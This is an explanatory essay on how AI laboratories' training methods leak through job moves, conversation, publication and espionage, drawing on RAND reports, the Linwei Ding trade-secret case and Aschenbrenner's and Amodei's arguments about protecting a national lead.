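# How AI training methods leak through people, and what that does to a lead

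## Algorithmic insights, model weights and what it means to lead

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) try to keep both their trained models and their training methods from rivals. A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. The training methods are called algorithmic insights or, in some writing, algorithmic secrets. Stealing the weights requires copying terabytes of data off a company's servers without setting off an alarm. Training methods can leak without any copying, because a researcher who leaves for a competitor remembers which methods worked and which failed. Her former employer cannot encrypt or take back what she remembers.

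She may not think of it as the company's property either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that former employees may carry proprietary insights without realising they are proprietary.

The difference matters because some proposed strategies for the transition to very capable AI, called lead-dependent plans, work only if a particular developer or country keeps a lead. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, usually given in months. Theft of the weights can eliminate much of a lead at once. A lead also shrinks when the follower learns the leader's methods, which can happen through hiring, conversation and published papers even if every server stays secure.

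### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the idea and the practical knowledge of how to implement it. It excludes computing power, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes general public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training), unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

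RAND's three groups correspond to stages in a model's life. Pretraining and training-time insights concern a model's design and the long, expensive stage in which it learns from an enormous body of data. One example is the Chinchilla finding, named after a DeepMind model, that developers had been making their models too big for their computing budgets, and that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same budget.

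Post-training insights apply to a model that has already been pretrained, and they tend to be cheap to apply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. With speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks the whole draft at once, which takes less time than having the large model write each word in turn.

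All of these examples come from published papers, and what laboratories now keep secret may look different. The groups also overlap. RAND lists distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, both as a training strategy and as a way to cut running costs.

Four properties affect how hard an insight is to keep secret. One is its size or complexity. A tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while a bespoke training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to take by accident. Another is how many people need access to it. A small team can keep a discovery to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers and infrastructure staff apply them, and each extra person who needs the details can pass them on.

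The medium of an insight matters too, because the same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A hacker could steal the code, a thief could take the document, and a stranger at a conference could learn the recipe by chatting with a developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore decline to match particular protections to particular kinds of insight. Insights also vary in observability, the extent to which outsiders can work them out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behaviour, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was plain to any competitor once such models were on sale.

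Two other properties affect how valuable an insight is to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other model families, hardware or tasks. A trick that helps only one architecture is a poor target. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, and RAND gives a range of weeks to years. It can end when a better method supersedes the insight or when someone else finds it independently, so a leader who leaks a method that rivals would have found in three weeks loses very little.

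Bulky insights are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's size and its value. Their example of a valuable insight compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The claim rests largely on the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. RAND's table of their expertise lists only one in AI research, against eight in security engineering or security leadership, so the panel is better suited to judging how secrets escape than how much of a working method fits into a phone call.

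### What a thief gains

Weights are valuable because their developer has already paid for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

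A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted model, because many safeguards reside in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two years before that report, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. RAND's count covers leaks of models that their makers had already shared with outsiders, which are easier than a break-in.

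A stolen model becomes outdated, however, because developers' effective compute keeps growing. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. The physical computing power used to train frontier models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. Together, the two rates increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. The thief can fine-tune the stolen copy, and its structure reveals some of the methods used to build it, but the developer is already training a successor with far more effective compute.

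An algorithmic insight raises the efficiency of every model its new owner trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. An adversary that had obtained the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made any language model it trained much more usable. They conclude that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model.

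A training method is of little use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though the group could still sell it to someone better equipped. Model weights are easier to use, since running a model takes far fewer resources than training one. A criminal gang would therefore usually gain more from the weights, while a state or large company that already trains its own models may gain more from the method.

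The Chinese developer DeepSeek saved a great deal of computing power through better methods, but it already had plenty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models as evidence that good methods can offset a shortage of hardware, since both competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training on about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the computing in V3's final training run. That figure excludes the earlier research and experiments, and RAND's own footnote cites an analysts' estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

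### How big a secret is

A model is far larger than a method. Dean (2025) tried to quantify the difference in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean imagines ranking everything new that a leading laboratory learns in a month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes. He counts an attack as successful if the attacker gets one kilobyte of that, about 170 words of English. Dean assumes that stealing the weights requires moving two terabytes in a month.

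Two terabytes divided by one kilobyte is two billion, not the ratio of around a million that Dean gives. A ratio of a million would fit a whole codebase, since 50,000 lines of 40 characters each come to two megabytes.

Moving two terabytes out in a month requires a steady flow of about 0.8 megabytes a second, and a company can restrict its data centres' outbound connections so that such a flow stands out or cannot happen. No comparable limit exists for 170 words, and Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees have broad access to the insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. RAND made a similar point about architecture in 2024, noting that so small a piece of information can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

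The kilobyte figure makes theft look slightly more effective than it is, because it leaves out tacit knowledge. This is skill that people cannot fully write down and learn mainly by working together, such as a feel for whether an odd training curve is harmless or means the run is failing. A stolen note contains none of this, but a newly hired researcher brings it, along with a memory of what does not work, which RAND's workshop notes also class as part of an insight. A job move can therefore transfer more than a theft of documents would, even if the researcher never breaks a confidence.

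RAND ranks those who might try to steal either asset by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a competent professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is either a team of ten with several months and $1 million, or an insider with little money but good access. OC4 is an ordinary operation by a leading state's intelligence service, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. OC5 is such a state's top priority, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each describe the protection needed against the attacker of the same number. Because the scale ranks attackers, it is poorly suited to ordinary job changes, in which nobody sets out to steal anything.

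### What a lead is supposed to buy

People want a lead for different reasons, which call for leads of different lengths. For people worried about AI safety, the most important reason is time. A developer 12 months ahead could stop for six months to test its newest system and fix the problems it finds, and still be ahead when it resumed. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put a rival in first place, and that rival may not pause at all. Whether a lead is long enough for a pause depends on how fast the follower closes the gap in the meantime. A follower who is also picking up the leader's methods closes it faster, so a lead that looked like 12 months at the start of the pause may turn out to have been eight.

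A lead can also give a country bargaining power. The leader can offer a rival access to its systems, or its own restraint, in return for agreement to limits, and the rival has more reason to accept if it does not expect to catch up soon. Theft undoes this bargaining power, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who steals weights could erase years of advantage and make the race between developers worse. A slow leak of methods would also weaken the leader's position, and the leader might not notice until negotiations had begun.

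Governments also have a military interest. For example, a state whose AI systems are much better than others' at finding software flaws can attack before others have learned to defend themselves, or repair its own systems first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call access to algorithmic insights a key lever in competition between great powers, because it affects how efficiently a country can progress in AI with the resources it has. Even a short lead may be worth something militarily if the state is willing to act quickly.

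Dean adds a reason why a modest lead might come to matter more than it does now. If AI systems speed up AI research, the developer with the better system also improves faster, and the gap compounds. *Security Forecast* assumes an American lead of about six months on that basis. This lead is a premise of a scenario, not a measurement. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027 and closes much of the gap. Dean estimates that before the theft, some 2,000 employees on the American side already have access to more than a tenth of each month's most important insights.

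## How training methods leave a laboratory through people

A training method can leave a laboratory when someone who knows it changes jobs, talks to an outsider or publishes a paper. A foreign government can also obtain it by recruiting, paying or threatening an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or techniques an adversary could use to obtain algorithmic insights without authorisation, in nine categories. Most of the categories concern computers, buildings and suppliers, and include techniques such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and breaking in.

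Thirty-eight of the 44 attack vectors come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND added the other six mainly because people can communicate an insight, which they cannot do with a file of weights. One is the risk from former employees, and another is elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret. Three involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is a technical attack in which an adversary tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

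The list covers only unauthorised transfers, so it leaves out published papers and the general skill a researcher lawfully takes to her next job, although both spread methods.

### Changing jobs

A researcher's memory of failed experiments can be very useful to a competitor that hires her. If her old team spent four months on an approach that never worked at scale, she can tell her new team to skip it without revealing anything about the method that did work.

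A researcher can generally change employers lawfully, though countries and American states differ in how far a contract can restrict this. She can also lawfully use her general skill in the new job, but she can't lawfully disclose her former employer's trade secrets, and she may not know which of the two she is doing.

When a researcher moves to a competitor, the move is publicly visible because people announce new jobs and update their online profiles, but there is almost no public trace of what she tells her new colleagues. Her former employer might grow suspicious if the competitor's next model improved in a familiar way, though the competitor could have found the same method independently.

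SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Between a fifth and a third of staff therefore left within two years. SignalFire also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These figures overstate the flow of methods between competitors, because many leavers will have known no valuable methods and some will have gone to universities or to companies that don't train models. Each leaver also counts equally in the figures, although one senior researcher may know more about training methods than 50 junior colleagues do.

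Employers sometimes sue. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in a federal court in California, alleging that he had accepted a job at OpenAI and shortly afterwards copied confidential files about xAI's Grok model. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to get at xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it.

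Neither complaint proves its allegations. The claim against the engineer at least had something definite to start from, since a company can search its logs for copied files. An employer has much less to show a court if a researcher leaves with only what she remembers.

### Talking

Researchers at competing laboratories often know each other from university, meet at the same conferences and have friends in common. Housemates who work for rival companies can pass on a useful idea over dinner without intending to. Just hearing that a risky approach worked elsewhere gives a team a much better case for spending computing power on it.

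An employee who shares a detail of a training method in conversation may be breaking her employment contract and, if the detail is a trade secret, the law. A listener who had no reason to think the information was confidential faces much less legal risk. The conversation leaves no trace unless somebody writes it down.

An adversary can use the same settings deliberately. In elicitation, the questioner keeps the conversation friendly and apparently collaborative, and chooses topics that encourage the other person to explain her work. She may never realise she was targeted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed, because their field values open discussion and because they may not know which technical details their employer regards as secret. Poster sessions, receptions, technical forums and chat groups are obvious places to try it. RAND's entry on elicitation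 cites a US government training aid but gives no example of an AI researcher who fell for the technique.

Surveillance can reveal a training method without anyone speaking to the researcher. RAND describes a directional microphone with a range of 150 metres, and notes that in 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers to bug East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil. A photograph of a whiteboard might be enough to steal a method, whereas someone trying to steal weights could use such surveillance only as one step in a larger operation, perhaps to learn a password. Researchers who work at home, in shared offices or while travelling are easier to watch than those in a guarded building.

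### Papers, talks and job advertisements

Publication is lawful when the employer approves it, and it leaves a complete, dated record. A good paper explains a method in enough detail for strangers to try it, although they still have to acquire the tacit knowledge. A talk can reveal more than the paper it is based on, because the speaker has to answer questions on the spot.

Methods can also leak before publication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that draft presentations, paper submissions and grant applications may describe an insight, and that companies may guard these extra copies less carefully than the original. A submitted paper also goes to reviewers, some of whom may work for competitors.

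Leading American laboratories have become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic. These policy changes do not show how much useful material still reaches the public. A six-month embargo protects a method for most of its useful life if the method would be out of date within six months anyway, but delays competitors only slightly if the method stays useful for several years.

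When laboratories publish less, other routes, such as hiring, can become more valuable to competitors. When a laboratory published most of what it learned, a competitor that hired one of its researchers gained mainly her skill. Now the competitor may also gain unpublished methods.

Job advertisements reveal much less about a laboratory's training methods. If a laboratory suddenly starts hiring specialists in one technique, its competitors can guess where it is investing, but they cannot tell whether the technique works. The advertisements are lawful and public. The laboratory can reveal less by describing the role more vaguely, but this makes it harder to find the right applicants.

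### Recruitment by Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Several senior people have moved openly from American companies to Chinese ones. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, hired former Microsoft executive Lu Qi in 2017 to oversee its AI work, and he left a year later (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 after a long career at Google. Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

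Such moves are lawful in themselves and are not evidence of theft. Each new employer gained someone who knew how a leading American company worked. The value of that knowledge depends on what the person had worked on and how recently, which outsiders cannot tell from an announcement or a job title.

The Chinese state also recruits through talent programmes that offer funding to people who bring useful skills to the country. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, described these efforts in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists "tacit knowledge for training" among the things China may want to steal, alongside model weights, algorithms and chips. Lohn draws a comparison with the machines that print the most advanced chips. A thief with the blueprints would still struggle to build one,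 and would then need engineers with decades of experience to keep it running.

Applying to a talent programme is not in itself a crime in the United States, but an applicant can get into legal trouble by hiding the connection from an employer or offering the employer's secrets. The application can also become evidence, because the applicant explains in writing what he can contribute.

Lohn says that China has also coerced AI researchers into coming, and he cites Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to make people living abroad return. He supports this with a general speech by an FBI director and names no AI researcher whom the campaign reached. The evidence for inducements is better than the evidence for coercion.

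Lohn also doubts that China wants everything the American laboratories have. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while China aims for the widest reach, with cheap, freely available models that are good enough for most purposes. China would therefore have less need for the newest training methods. But Lohn thinks the incentive to steal is growing, because the leading models now offer a real advantage in finding software flaws. China can also pursue American technology without recruiting anyone, for instance through distillation.

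Some of what engineers know may also be moving from their heads into files. Lohn argues that as companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they turn their engineers' experience into machine-readable text. A hacker could then steal some of the knowledge that previously left only with a person.

### Bribery, coercion and planted staff

Intelligence services have long recruited people who already have access to secrets. Some want money and others act on their beliefs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba because of her political views. An employee with a grudge against a laboratory might cooperate for much less.

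An agent can extort an employee by persuading them to do something that seems harmless, then revealing that it was a serious breach, perhaps a crime, and threatening to report it unless they keep cooperating. RAND also lists seduction as a method, and suggests that targets are easy to approach because the frontier AI research community is small and holds frequent social events.

A patient adversary could instead train its own agent to be an attractive job candidate. This is expensive, but once hired, the agent has legitimate access and can learn tacit knowledge by working alongside other employees. An adversary could also target the company itself by offering an investment or grant that looks innocent, then using it as leverage to demand access.

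All of these methods can expose everything the employee knows or can access. They are mostly illegal, and they leave clues in payments, messages and travel. The company's own records may show little, because the employee's work requires her to open the files. RAND's examples of bribery come from government and the armed forces, including US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China. They show that states use these methods against valuable targets, which now include AI laboratories. The Navy and FBI cases do not show whether any state has yet planted or bribed someone inside an AI laboratory.

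### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, an engineer Google hired in 2019, committed the most fully documented theft from a leading AI company. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs, and they classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

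The documents described Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Most of this concerns how to build and run the machines used to train models. Some of it may count as algorithmic insight under RAND's broad definition, but the case is poor evidence about the theft of training recipes.

In mid-2022 Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. One of its documents mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern swiped Ding's badge at Google's offices to make him appear to be at work.

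Bloomberg Government attributes Ding's exposure to a public presentation he gave to investors in China. Google learned of the presentation in late 2023, months after the uploads had ended, and locked him out of its network. If Ding had looked for money more discreetly, Google might have taken longer to find out.

His lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

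In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned the period from May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was taking the files, and Ding did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023. Chhabria described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

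On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine of $25,000, the figure given in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

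The US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October 2026. It said one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus, founded by the former Baidu executive Lu Qi, denies having invested, according to The Straits Times. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

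Only the verdict that Ding stole trade secrets still stands, and it is subject to appeal. The government has not proved that he stole them for the Chinese state. The State Department made the claim about MiraclePlus in a sanctions decision, not at a trial.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the 2025 indictment in this case as their only example of the risk from former employees, although Ding still worked at Google when he took the files. The case also illustrates why known cases are a poor guide to how methods usually leave. Copied files have dates and owners, and prosecutors can show them to a jury. A researcher who left with the same knowledge in her head would have left no comparable evidence, so the shortage of such cases does not show that such losses are rare.

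### How RAND's experts ranked the routes

Because so few cases have been detected, RAND relied heavily on its 20 experts. Half attended the two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and half filled in written worksheets. RAND also interviewed eight experts in more depth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the espionage term for getting information from or through people. The participants worried about recruited spies and about employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk.

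The experts thought that even an OC1 amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems, staff who can be tricked into helping, and weaknesses in outside software. These routes need little skill because they depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. The experts thought tampering with hardware before it reaches the laboratory would be much harder, because it takes factory connections or physical access that amateurs lack.

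The scores are less precise than they look, because RAND produced the one-to-five scale by combining each expert's yes-or-no answer on whether an attack was feasible. A five means that nearly all the experts thought the attack possible. The scores don't measure how much easier one attack is than another, or how often attacks happen.

The experts' fields may also have influenced the result. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks, and people tend to take seriously the threats they know best. RAND seems to have been aware of this, since its scheme for analysing the discussions includes a label for cases where a participant's background or interests shaped what they thought important. The participants spoke anonymously, which probably made them franker, but readers therefore cannot check what experience lay behind a judgement.

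A panel like this is good evidence that methods can leak by a given route, especially when people who have defended companies or studied espionage agree. It cannot measure how many methods leave by each route. RAND also did not try to estimate the damage from losing a particular insight, so its ranking does not show how many months of a lead are lost through conversation, hiring or spying.

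## The case for guarding methods before weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American laboratories need to protect their training methods years before they need to protect their model weights. He worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company dismissed him in spring 2024. He says this came after he sent its board a memo about security. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and defended it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

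The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive as early as 2027. He wanted the United States to get there one or two years ahead of China, a lead he thought would leave a reasonable margin to make the technology safe.

### What a stolen method would be worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. He thinks this has mattered about as much as building larger clusters, the groups of chips on which developers train models. At that rate, having methods two years ahead of a rival's is equivalent to having a cluster about ten times as large, and a four-year lead is equivalent to one about a hundred times as large.

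The United States already accepts heavy costs to restrict China's access to chips. Aschenbrenner guessed that these export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. If so, a full leak of one year's improvements in American training methods would cancel the effect.

He thought a change of approach might matter even more than efficiency. Developers were running out of good text to train on, and he expected that making existing models larger would stop improving them, a limit he called the data wall. Laboratories were looking for ways past it, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. He argued that without those methods, a Chinese laboratory would be stuck however many chips it had.

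He put methods first because nobody in 2024 could steal the weights of an AGI, which did not yet exist, and GPT-4's weights would soon be obsolete. But researchers were already discovering the methods that would go into AGI, and a thief could use them in every later training run.

Aschenbrenner still wanted companies to start on weight security immediately, since secure data centres take years to design and build. He most feared that China would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research just before such models began to speed up progress. He put methods first because of timing, and by his own timeline the years in which they matter more are nearly over, and both would need protection by late 2026.

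His estimate of the rate is reasonable, and almost matches the halving every eight months that the research group Epoch AI found in a 2024 study of language models. The length of the lead is much less certain. If a rival's methods are only seven months out of date, then at the same rate the lead is worth a cluster about twice as large, not ten times. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of roughly seven months since 2023. That gap reflects chips as well as methods, so the difference in methods alone could be larger or smaller.

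Aschenbrenner assumed that the laboratories would lock down first when he described a two-year lead to Patel, so a short gap does not refute him. He can argue that leaks have kept the gap short. But published papers and skilled Chinese researchers would also keep it short, and better security would not reduce those researchers' skill.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants a long lead, but in February 2025 he told ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". Anthropic has since said that the United States and its allies might still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says China has stayed close through evasion of the export controls and distillation, neither of which requires a researcher to reveal a method.

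### Would a rival find the methods anyway?

Patel asked why Chinese researchers would not work out a method for themselves if it is simple enough to write on a napkin. And if the method depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, a thief would need Radford more than his code.

Aschenbrenner replied that know-how has several layers. The general approach, such as training a model to predict the next word across the whole internet, takes little time to explain, but making it work requires many more details. Keeping a huge training run going also takes tacit engineering skill, which he expected China to develop on its own. Patel asked why Chinese engineers could develop that skill but not the new reinforcement-learning methods. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and turned to the history of the atomic bomb.

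In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and he reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project pursued heavy water instead, and without Fermi's figures it had nothing to check Bothe's against. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb, though historians have given other reasons for its failure, including a lack of money and official support. The episode still shows that withholding a result can keep a rival from correcting a mistake, but this helps only if the rival makes the mistake and has no other way to discover it.

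Patel answered that Soviet scientists thought they could improve on the American atomic bomb design, but the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria ordered them to copy it. He took this as a sign that several groups often reach the same invention at about the same time, so keeping a secret gains the leader only a few months. Aschenbrenner insisted that the lead would be two years, but added that even six months would make a huge difference once AI speeds up AI research. This last argument is stronger than the one about the hundredfold cluster, because it holds even if rivals eventually find every method themselves.

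Physical controls also reinforced nuclear secrecy. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which states could control. A training method requires no such material. The nearest equivalent is advanced chips, which a government can restrict whether or not the methods are secret.

### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

Amodei agrees with Aschenbrenner that a method can be both tiny and very valuable. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, said "they may be succeeding", and asked the US government for more help defending AI companies.

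He gave no example, but the price is plausible for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. A few lines of code that cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run by a tenth would save $100 million on first use. He suspects that thieves are succeeding but did not report a known theft, and Anthropic would benefit from the help he asked for.

Amodei had already described the problem in a 2023 interview with Patel. He said some secrets were like "a one line equation" and others were more complicated. Anthropic had begun to limit who knew about what it calls compute multipliers, changes to a model's architecture that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra chips. Employees learned about a multiplier only if they needed it. Very few employees could therefore leak all of them, though more could leak one. He said that if everyone in a company of 1,000 knew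 every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he was equally sure it would have a spy.

Amodei does not share Aschenbrenner's ranking. Aschenbrenner calls protecting methods a much bigger deal than export controls on chips, while Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that those controls were the most important policy for American national security. Amodei reasons that more chips will always give a developer a better model, whatever its methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes a milder version of the same position, listing the protection of technological secrets after preserving America's advantage in computing power.

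### Dozens of people and the trading-firm comparison

Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy is possible because few people need the full details of any one method. He estimated that in 2024 thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at each laboratory needed the implementation details of a particular breakthrough. A laboratory could vet those people, separate them from other projects and monitor them intensively.

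Even if only dozens of people know each breakthrough, a laboratory could have hundreds of people to watch. With 20 important methods and 30 people on each, it would have up to 600. There would be fewer if the groups overlapped, but then some people would know several methods. The people who know these methods are also the ones competitors most want to hire. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance emailed almost everyone on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them a senior job. That is hearsay, but competitors have an obvious incentive to recruit these people. Vetting might catch a spy, but it would not stop an honest researcher from resigning.

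He also concedes that more people may need to know the basic idea. This weakens his estimate, because he told Patel that the basic idea is the part that takes the least time to pass on. A single equation can stay within a small team even if it is easy to explain, but a few dozen people cannot keep a broad change of approach to themselves for long when the whole company has to reorganise around it.

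Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, as evidence that companies can keep compact secrets. Several people told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. Yet firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets and continue to make money.

Many trading firms make departing employees wait a year or more before joining a competitor, often on full pay. By then, the strategies they know may no longer work. Most AI laboratories lack this protection. Most of the leading American ones have their headquarters in California, where almost all non-compete agreements are unenforceable, so a researcher there can leave one laboratory and start at another within days.

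A trading firm is also more likely to notice a leak, because a competitor that uses the same strategy takes some of the profit. In April 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two former Jane Street traders. It alleged that the traders had taken a valuable options strategy with them, and it cited a sharp fall in its own profits. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled that December. An AI laboratory gets no such warning, because its model works just as well after a rival copies the method.

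Anyone who obtains a trading strategy also has good reason to keep it secret, because it becomes less profitable as more people use it. But an AI developer that gives its models away may publish its methods too, as DeepSeek did with R1.

The comparison therefore shows that a company can keep a compact secret from competitors for a while, particularly if contracts slow departures. Aschenbrenner uses trading firms only as a model for defence against ordinary commercial espionage, and the comparison does not show that a company can keep such a secret from a foreign intelligence service.

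### Proposed measures and what they would cost

Aschenbrenner thinks only a joint effort with the government could defend against a state. He wants all data centres, including those that run finished models, to have no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base. He also wants close inspection of the hardware supply chain, approval from several people before anyone runs code, strict limits on outside software, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

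Aschenbrenner refers readers to RAND's 2024 report on weights for details of his proposed security measures, most of which protect computers and files. Isolating a data centre does not affect what a researcher remembers, but he also proposes restricting researchers through security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and strict compartmentalisation. All research staff would work in rooms built to keep out eavesdroppers, and the government could threaten leakers with prison. He also calls for "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". These restrictions address knowledge that a company cannot encrypt, but he does not say how long a researcher would have to stay or what law would keep her there.

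Security on this scale would slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that this presents the laboratories with a collective-action problem. A laboratory that alone accepts a 10 per cent slowdown falls behind its American competitors, but if all of them accept it, none loses ground to the others and the country keeps its lead. He would rather have research proceed at 90 per cent of full speed and stay secret than proceed at full speed and have everything stolen at once. He adds that the government will eventually insist on strict security anyway, and that a sudden crackdown would disrupt research more than gradual tightening.

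The argument also holds when only some progress leaks. Suppose unprotected laboratories make 100 units of progress a year and 40 leak to a rival, leaving an advantage of 60. Perfect security that slowed progress by 10 per cent would leave an advantage of 90. In this simple model, perfect security is worth having whenever the share that leaks is larger than the slowdown. If security causes the same 10 per cent slowdown but stops only half the leaks, it is worth having once more than about 18 per cent of progress would otherwise leak.

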